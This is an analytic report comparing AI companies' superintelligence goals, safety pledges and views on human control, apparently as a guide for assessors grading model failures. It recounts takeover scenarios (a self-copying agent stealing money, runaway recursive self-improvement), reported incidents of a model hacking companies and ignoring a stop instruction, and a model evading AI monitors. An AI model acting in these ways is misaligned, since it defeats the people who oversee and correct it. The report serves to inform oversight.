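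Meta's one formal check is its board, whose independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a real limit on Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who controls the company. He says that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. But the check applies only at release, like OpenAI's condition of November 2025, even though Zuckerberg considers unreleased models the greatest danger.

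Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote criticism from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause on advanced AI. Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone could control something far more capable. Zuckerberg's theory of many competing agents does not directly address this objection, because the hack by Meta's model was a failure to control a single existing model.

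### What Meta's AI chief had written before

Three months earlier, Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg chose to lead the labs, had co-written an unusually stark account of this risk with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This definition requires a much wider margin over people than any Zuckerberg has given.

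They describe three ways in which people could lose control:

- Companies and armies hand over one decision after another because those that refuse fall behind, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or the country's defences.
- One person deliberately releases a capable agent without safeguards, and it copies itself to other data centres and steals money to keep going.
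- AI systems take over AI research entirely, and progress outruns the safeguards.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the third an intelligence recursion. Its example is ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper says that if people start such a process at full speed with the best existing safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

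They base this partly on the state of current models. To control the recursion, people have to control its first step, but safeguards for current systems are only partly reliable. No one can rehearse the later steps either, because a failed rehearsal could itself be the disaster. Safety engineers normally improve a system by letting it fail on a small scale and fixing it, but here they might get only one attempt.

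If this is right, it directly affects how to grade a failure at a company that plans to let its AI improve itself. The model that ignored a stop instruction might be the one that begins the self-improvement, or the direct predecessor of that model. The argument applies only to failures in models that could do AI research, so it would not raise the grade of a failure in a shopping assistant.

Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that a chance of igniting the atmosphere above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that governments in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control, because losing to a rival would seem worse. They do not think a voluntary halt would work, and expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

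Wang's paper and Zuckerberg's essay both predict that competition will push developers towards self-improving AI, but they draw different conclusions. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treat that pressure as the reason people may lose control. Zuckerberg treats it as a reason for Meta and others to build more computing capacity and take part. They also disagree about who should have the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and in hacking critical infrastructure, so capabilities useful for weapons must not spread freely. Zuckerberg thinks wide distribution makes systems safer over time, though he supports export controls on chips and suggests giving governments early access to new models.

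The paper shows that Wang, who heads Meta's labs, knew the case for treating self-improvement as the most dangerous step. An assessor should not record the paper as Meta's position, because Wang wrote it with two people from outside Meta before he joined the company, and he may have changed his mind.

### A target or a product

There is a good case that "personal superintelligence" is just a product description. Osmonbekov points out that the vision is very domestic. Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, none of which needs superintelligence in the usual sense. Fortune (2025) had similarly complained that the July letter's pitch for AI in smart glasses did not match the scale of Meta's spending. Some sceptics in The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* go further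 and regard the phrase as new branding for a business that still depends on engagement and advertising.

Other parts of the August essay support taking the word literally. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to help discover drugs, run sizeable companies with a handful of people, and make most of the world's software verifiably secure. He thinks self-improvement could produce one system more powerful than all others combined. A company that wanted only a better household assistant would not need a plan for that. Elsewhere, he has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

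The two readings are compatible, because "personal" describes who will direct the system and "superintelligence" describes how capable it will be. In 2025 the product reading was at least as plausible as the other, since Zuckerberg had said much more about glasses than about capability. The plan to allocate computing power to self-improvement now makes a real superintelligence target the more plausible reading, although that target has no threshold.

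An assessor should therefore record a capability target and a distribution plan separately. Without a defined threshold for superintelligence, Meta might announce that it had delivered personal superintelligence when it had only released a very good assistant. The announcement alone would be no reason to grade that assistant's failures more severely. Nor should an assessor treat a failure as trivial because it happened in a household product, since the model behind the product might also be used to do research on its successor.

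### What Safe Superintelligence promised

Safe Superintelligence has published only a short statement of its goal. The founders, Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, wrote that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to treat safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, and to advance capability as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Because the company would sell nothing until then, they expected to avoid the commercial pressure that other labs face.

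Read literally, this condition is stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI proposes that a developer should prove its safeguards at certain thresholds, while SSI has promised that safety will be ahead at all times, including during training. But "ahead" needs a measure that applies to both safety and capability, and SSI has not offered one. Being ahead could mean that the lab can detect any bad behaviour its present model is capable of, or that it must know how to control the next model before training it, which is much harder. An outsider cannot tell from the promise which of these SSI means.

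When SSI launched, Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for work such as removing abusive posts. So he was thinking of catastrophic accidents. The comparison also suggests a standard of proof, because a nuclear operator has to convince an outside regulator that its plant is safe and report serious faults even when nothing leaks. SSI has published nothing that would let an outsider judge it by that standard.

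### How Sutskever's plan has changed

SSI originally planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without releasing weaker systems first. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether this was still the plan, and he answered "Maybe". He still saw an advantage in staying out of a market that forces labs into difficult trade-offs. But he said superintelligence might take a long time, and he now thought people need to see powerful AI at work because they cannot otherwise imagine it.

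Patel also objected that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, found failures and fixed them. He knew of no field where engineers had made something safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Sutskever replied that he would release the system gradually even on a straight shot, and that the only question was what to release first. This brings SSI much closer to the other labs than its founding statement suggests. Sutskever hedged about whether his change of mind would alter the company's plans.

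His idea of superintelligence is also unusual. He compares it to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. By the usual definition, such a system might not be superintelligent when released, because it would not yet exceed the best humans at much. It could become so later as copies of it learned different jobs and, as Patel suggested, pooled what they knew. Tests before release could not cover everything the system learned afterwards, so SSI would have to keep checking whether it still controlled the system for as long as the system kept learning.

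Sutskever told Patel that "the whole problem is the power". He worried that a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible aim so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results. He thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he was not sure how. OpenAI reached a similar view a year later and has not settled on a method either.

Sutskever favoured building AI that cares for all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because he expects AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be the wrong criterion for anyone who wants people to stay in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best one. The exchange matters to an assessor because it means that "safe" in SSI's name might describe a benevolent system that nobody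 can overrule.

Sutskever also said nobody yet knows how to build the system he has in mind. He expects present methods to keep improving for a while and then stall, because today's models generalise much worse than people do, meaning they perform badly in situations unlike their training. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

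If Sutskever is right about methods, a failure in one of today's models is weaker evidence about SSI's eventual product than about a future model from OpenAI or Meta, because a system built differently may not have the same fault. But he suspects that unreliable generalisation is also part of what makes alignment hard. In that case, a model that behaves well in tests and badly in an unfamiliar situation has the fault that SSI needs to fix.

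### What SSI has confirmed in 2026

The main confirmed event is a July investment by the chip maker Nvidia. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake and that SSI expects its computing power to grow tenfold within twelve months. Neither company disclosed the sum, but a source put it at several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, which relays a report by The Information. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion.

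SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration when Nvidia invested. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal after "rare access" to SSI's secret research. So at least one outsider has examined the work and found it promising, but Nvidia examined it as a potential investor and also gains a large customer for its chips. Its approval is some evidence that SSI's methods are worth scaling up, but almost no evidence that they are safe.

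Rumours of a first model followed in late August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to a model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name the model, but *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected his post with SSI, partly because another investor, Gavin Baker, had said that the company planned to launch a model that month. In October, Singh's account of SSI still covered only its funding and mission. An assessor should leave that entry blank until SSI confirms a release.

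机器之心 reports that by late August SSI had made no research results public, and that for most of its existence its website had contained only the mission statement and a link for job applicants. SSI has also published no safety method, test results or rule for when it would stop. It may have all of these in private, and there can be good reasons to keep research on powerful systems secret. But if one of its models ignored an instruction to stop, people outside the company might not find out, and so could not assess the failure.

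## Recording the goal: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and others

OpenAI, Meta and SSI all use the word "superintelligence", which makes their goals easy to find. Anthropic usually says "powerful AI", Google DeepMind says "AGI", and xAI's official mission is to understand the universe. An assessor who searched only for "superintelligence" would miss the goal at Anthropic, even though many people see Anthropic as the leader in AI development (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

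Searching for the word "superintelligence" can also make a company's goal look more ambitious than it is. Microsoft, for example, uses the word for something more limited than OpenAI does. The assessor needs to compare the systems that companies describe by how broad the systems' abilities would be, how far they would exceed people's, how many copies would run, and whether the systems would build their own successors.

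### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI before he and six other employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay on his website, he called AGI an imprecise term and preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

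One copy of this model might not be superintelligent, because "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" sets no margin. All the copies together are another matter. By Google DeepMind's benchmark for superintelligence, they would have to outdo in about a year what tens of thousands of experts achieve in ten. Taking 50,000 experts, and the low end of Amodei's figures for speed and number of copies, the amounts of work are:

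experts: 50,000 people × 10 years = 500,000 expert-years

powerful AI: 1,000,000 copies × 10 times human speed × 1 year = 10,000,000 expert-years

Amodei's system would do twenty times as much work as the experts, though this figure overstates its advantage. Copies of one model share the same blind spots and, as Amodei himself notes, more thinking doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. The margin is still large enough that an assessor should record "powerful AI" as a superintelligence goal and note that Anthropic uses a different name for it.

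In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that frontier companies aim to build superintelligence, "an AI system much smarter than any human". He was explaining his resignation and describing the whole industry, so his post supports recording superintelligence as Anthropic's goal but does not prove what the company's own plans contain.

Amodei's dates are forecasts, like Altman's. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought it likely within one to two years. But in his essay that month, "The Adolescence of Technology", he allowed that it could also be considerably further away.

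### What Amodei has said about control and stopping

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development more than about the goal. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he took seriously the possibility that a powerful AI could develop its own aims and overpower people, though he did not think this was inevitable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he saw a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage without fast and intelligent intervention. He also doubted whether our social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield" such power (quoted in Kahn, 2026). Even so, he argued that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was unworkable.

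By 12 September, in the first "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wanted developers to slow down whenever safeguards could not keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* gives his reasons. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people significantly. He believed researchers could now use extra time well because current models provide much more evidence about how AI fails. He thought that another year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially. He also warned that within six to twelve months, AI without sufficient safeguards might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet.

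However, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

That last clause specifies what would count as giving up the goal, which Meta and SSI do not specify. It is also broader than OpenAI's conditions on deployment, because it would end AI development. But it depends on what Anthropic believes, and Amodei does not say what evidence would change that belief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

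The word "safely" is unclear here without a number, or at least a comparison. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. His estimate covers AI from every developer, and Amodei may think the risk is lower. But if Anthropic's leaders accepted a similar figure, they would hardly mean by "safely" what people mean when they call a bridge safe.

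Amodei would probably reply that the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. On this view, Anthropic's participation would be justified if it made the whole industry less dangerous, even while the total risk stayed high. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which safer practices attract researchers and customers, and rivals copy them. He admits that it works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

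One of Amodei's three reasons against a halt, the worry about authoritarian states, is an argument against stopping alone. It would have little force against a halt that every country joined and could verify, though the other two reasons would still apply. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say which kinds of halt he opposes. The answer would help an assessor judge whether Anthropic pursues superintelligence because others do or because it wants the result.

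### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's public goal is AGI, built responsibly and for the benefit of humanity. In its most detailed account of control, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues plan for AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider it plausible that developers will build such AI by 2030. They also assume that AI will not stop at the human level and that it may speed up its own development. So the company is already preparing for AI beyond its official target, as its later study of the path from AGI to ASI confirms.

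Shah and colleagues also assume that capability will not make large, sudden jumps unless developers sharply increase computing power or research effort. If so, developers can test safeguards on one generation of models and learn something about the next, which makes a present failure a useful warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more pessimistic and argues that nobody can rehearse the later steps of a self-improvement process. The two views are closer than they look, because even a smooth relationship between effort and capability could produce startling changes from month to month if AI systems doing research multiplied the effort.

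The paper proposes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model to pursue the right goals, using AI tools to help people judge its work. They then restrict its access and monitor its behaviour, as they would with an untrusted employee, to prevent harm even if the training failed. A monitoring failure at Google DeepMind would therefore be a failure of the safeguard meant for a misaligned model.

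Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, warned in a July 2026 essay that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them. According to Business Standard, he proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. He cited the same proposal as context when he welcomed Amodei's September essay. He has not said that Google DeepMind would stop without such a body.

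### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, who then led Microsoft's consumer AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 in the essay "Towards Humanist Superintelligence". He wanted very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. It would mostly work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and would not be an unbounded, highly autonomous system. He told Reuters at the time that he saw a route to medical superintelligence within two or three years.

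A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else would be no more superintelligent than a chess program. If Microsoft keeps to these limits, an assessor who gives its stated goal the same weight as OpenAI's will overstate the danger. But the limits are hard to check, because Suleyman did not say how narrow a system has to be, and good specialised models have so far usually been built from general ones.

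He was unusually direct about control, writing that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from human control. That is a clearer commitment than Amodei's because it depends on the system's behavior, rather than on whether the company "came to believe differently". Microsoft would still decide when the condition applies.

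### xAI and Alibaba

xAI's stated mission does not mention a level of capability at all. Musk supplies the target in his own remarks. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he predicted AI smarter than any one person by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all of humanity together in about 2030 or 2031. The second milestone would count as superintelligence under nearly any definition.

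Musk has said for more than a decade that people will then become "like pet Labradors", and he repeated it in 2026. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* treats this as a warning about people's future status, not as support for giving up control. That interpretation is fair, because Musk also backs technology to connect human brains with computers so that people keep an advantage. But he does not expect control alone to prevent this outcome. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be foolish to assume that people could control an intelligence vastly greater than theirs, and put his hopes in giving AI the right values.

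When an xAI model fails, an assessor should take seriously Musk's view that humans will eventually lose control of AI. If they will, the model's values have to be right by then, and people need working oversight until then to find out whether they are. Musk's proposal that competitors review each other's models before release would help with this, though it covers only release.

Alibaba has stated the goal of superintelligence as plainly as almost any Chinese developer. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself. He linked the goal to Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over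 three years. On control, he was optimistic that people and superintelligent AI would find new ways to work together.

Wu was speaking to cloud customers and investors, and Alibaba sells the computing power he forecasts they will need. That sales interest is a reason to discount his confidence, but a weaker reason to ignore the goal, which he stated on the company's behalf and tied to a budget.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

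Anthropic's stated view of control became the subject of a public argument on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported for Axios that rival executives were pushing back against the idea, common inside the company, that people should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should do so safely instead of fighting to keep it. Critics call this "handoverism".

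The best argument for it starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on a human driver is hard to defend. If AI later becomes demonstrably better than humans at curing disease or preventing disasters, people could die because humans are too proud to let it decide.

The analogy works well for tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as driving, where everyone counts crashes the same way. A city that regrets its self-driving taxis can also ban them. But people have no agreed measure of whether an AI has distributed a country's wealth well, and a society that had handed over its courts and army might be unable to reverse the decision. In this grading, delegation becomes loss of control when people can no longer reverse it.

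The same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Amodei denied that he favoured a handover. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", even if AI would govern better. He thinks people are entitled to govern themselves even if autocracy produces faster or better decisions, as its defenders have claimed since ancient times. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his conclusion that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security".

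He separated governance from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He wanted possible limits on AI that builds AI, because it might improve faster than people could control it. He said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

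Most of the record that Mills cites fits Amodei's distinction. In a February interview, Amodei wanted to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which is a view about tasks. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A passage in "Machines of Loving Grace" fits less well. There he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He offered this as one possibility and said the criteria might be derived from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

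A slide that came out in litigation is the most striking evidence, but also the weakest. It described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, who dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval and says it was not Amodei speaking. He finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that someone building AI at a large lab told her he saw no option other than a handover once superintelligence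 existed. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it better than everyone dying. Such estimates are hard to interpret because a survey could count this man as either a supporter or a pessimist.

Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed the handover view. Because both Amodei and Leike are on record against it, an assessor should record Anthropic's stated position as human control and note the unnamed employees separately.

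### Whether anyone has a plan for keeping control

A company can reject handing control to AI and still cause it to happen. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that a note marks as his own view, Dean Ball describes competitive pressure that leads owners to let AI run their companies because human managers only slow them down. In his account, people then lose control of the economy, although nobody has voted for that or even recommended it. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about the same pressure.

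This is the best objection to Amodei's distinction between governing and automating tasks, because enough automated tasks could add up to government. It applies equally to OpenAI, which employs Ball and wants an automated AI researcher. Ball finds the outcome outrageous and argues that people should keep their primacy. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that, as remedies, he considered restricting AI information to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer objects that this would create a monopoly. Only a very small number of people would then remain in control.

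Altman and Alexandr Wang have both defended human agency in public. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and Wang wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society. In these remarks, neither explains how people would keep control of something much smarter than they are.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes, in Mowshowitz's summary, that developers use AI to monitor and control other AI. They would keep well-aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones could never endanger the world. The plan is attractive because it doesn't require every system to be perfectly aligned, just as a police force doesn't need to eliminate crime. Barak thinks that on the current path the attempt will fail and people will quickly lose control, so his proposal also needs a limit on the rate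 of progress.

Mowshowitz replies that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce such a limit, and that the rest amounts to improving present methods and hoping. He thinks other companies are in the same position. In his view, they know that people do not want a handover, they have no better arrangement that would last, and they talk about democracy hoping that somebody will work it out later, perhaps with the AI's help. In his early December survey he wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

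His criticism fairly describes what the companies have published. OpenAI's evolving limits have no numbers, Meta's competing agents might share one fault, and Amodei's slower pace allows more time for research whose result nobody knows. Microsoft's narrow systems come closest to a real alternative, but only because a system that stayed narrow would not be superintelligent in the usual sense.

The companies can fairly answer that a ban needs an enforceable limit too. Somebody would have to decide which systems were too capable, measure them, and persuade China to accept the same limit. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make the problem of China manageable. The disagreement is then about which limit governments could enforce, a fixed one below superintelligence or one that rises as safeguards improve. A fixed limit is easier to check, but it gives up more of the benefit.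 A rising limit gives companies more room to argue that they are ready to build more capable systems.

Barak's version is useful to an assessor, even if it is incomplete, because it shows what has to keep working. If people are to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, a model that gets past its monitors has defeated the main defence.

### The companies compared

The dates in the table are forecasts by company leaders or researchers, since none of these companies has published a binding deadline for superintelligence.

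| Company | Word used | Target date | Condition attached | Stated view on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence; AGI in its official mission | No deadline; Altman said in February 2026 that an early form may be a couple of years away | Proof of safeguards at each capability threshold, as a proposal for all labs | Even aligned superintelligence may be beyond control, so its capability needs limits |
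| Meta | Personal superintelligence | "In the next few years" | Each release must meet safety criteria that the board approves | Many agents working for different people will restrain one another |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | No company date; Sutskever guesses 2030 to 2045 | Safety must always stay ahead of capability | Sutskever would cap the power of the strongest systems but is unsure how |
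| Anthropic | Powerful AI | No deadline; Amodei said in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away | It would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely | Careful training, inspection and a slower pace can keep the risk small; people must govern |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | No deadline; its 2025 safety paper considers 2030 plausible | None on the goal itself; Hassabis wants an industry body to test models before release | Train models to be aligned, and restrict and monitor them in case that fails |
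| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | No general date; Suleyman saw a route to a medical version by 2027 or 2028 | It would stop developing a system that might run away from human control | Keep systems limited in scope and autonomy; nobody can yet guarantee safety |
| xAI | No capability level in its mission; Musk says superintelligence | Musk forecasts AI smarter than all people together in about 2030 or 2031 | None on the goal itself; Musk wants rivals to review models before release | People cannot count on controlling a vastly greater intelligence, so its values must be right |
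| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | None in Wu's 2025 speech | None in Wu's 2025 speech | People and superintelligent AI will find new ways to work together |

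## Checking the words against plans and conduct

A company's statements about superintelligence are weak evidence until someone compares them with its conduct. An assessor can check the stated goal by asking whether the company has put money and dated milestones behind it. To check the promise of control, the assessor can ask whether the company has given up anything to keep it, such as time, revenue or computing power. A company can publish a promise it doesn't mean, but it is less likely to make such sacrifices for it.

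The two results affect a grade differently because a well-funded goal makes it more likely that stronger models will follow the one that failed, while a promise the company has already spent money on makes it more likely that somebody will fix the fault before those models arrive.

### Money and milestones for the goal

Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. Both figures are for planned spending, and they cover different periods, so the second is not necessarily a cut. The lower figure still averages about $120 billion a year, while ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue in August 2026 at about $40 billion. The plan therefore depended on investors or on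 revenue that OpenAI did not yet have.

Meta's plan is easier to believe because its advertising business makes large profits. At the start of 2026, the company expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, up from about $72 billion in 2025. It told investors that the increase would support both its superintelligence labs and its core business, but it did not split the figure between them, so outsiders can't tell how much is for superintelligence.

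A plan to automate AI research is stronger evidence that a company is pursuing superintelligence than building data centres, which it would need even if it only wanted to sell better assistants. Automating research is how a company would expect to get from present models to far stronger ones. In October 2025 Altman set targets of September 2026 for an automated research "intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. He and Pachocki softened the second target in June 2026, but OpenAI repeated the March 2028 date in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and announced that it had reached the intern stage. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

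OpenAI wrote that definition, took the measurements and announced the result itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, so these interventions do not refute the claim. But the assessor should record the milestone as company-reported until somebody else has tested it.

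Outsiders have examined similar evidence at Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company invited METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed help from AI was a large part of the reason. Although Anthropic chose to give METR access, METR made the estimate itself, so it is better evidence that Anthropic is moving towards its goal than any essay by the company's chief executive.

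### Promises of control that companies dropped or rewrote

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power is the clearest example of a numerical promise. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) writes that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and cites Fortune's reporting that it never delivered the computing power. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the team's disbanding is not in dispute. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to shiny products.

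The pledge was precise, but outsiders could not measure whether OpenAI was keeping it. OpenAI has also grown so much since 2023 that a fifth of the computing power it had then would be a small share now, and it may have used that much on safety research under other names. Without figures from the company, the assessor can record that OpenAI closed the team and reportedly broke the pledge, but not how much computing power the team received.

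Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. In passages quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay development only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It argues that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that it could be counterproductive for one developer to adopt strict measures regardless of what the others do.

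Companies can revise their safety commitments without weakening them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He expected companies to rewrite these commitments often, and thought critics should look at whether the rewriting settles open questions. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards, so he has an interest in the matter, but his point is sound, because a company that could never amend its safety rules would be slow to write any.

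An assessor can judge whether a revised policy fixes a flaw or weakens a commitment by applying the old and new versions to the same situation. Suppose Anthropic's next model becomes too capable for its safeguards while a rival is two weeks behind. The 2023 policy required a pause. Under the 2026 policy Anthropic could continue, because a two-week lead is hardly significant. The new policy therefore requires less of the company in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It may still be the wiser policy if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead.

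The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework still commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

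The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is harder to settle. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that in both accounts, senior staff in existing teams take charge of separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

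The argument is partly about whether people spread across different teams still count as one team. Constantin had concluded that no single team has a complete overview any longer. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, since one executive does. But there are other reasons for concern. Adnkronos reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, has moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and that Johannes Heidecke, the previous safety chief, has left. It also lists three earlier safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved since 2024.

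Who can hold back a dangerous model matters more for grading than how the company is organised. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its safeguards. The leaders already had that power before the summer reorganisation, so keeping the Preparedness team intact would not have removed it.

### The pauses, delays and shelved release of 2026

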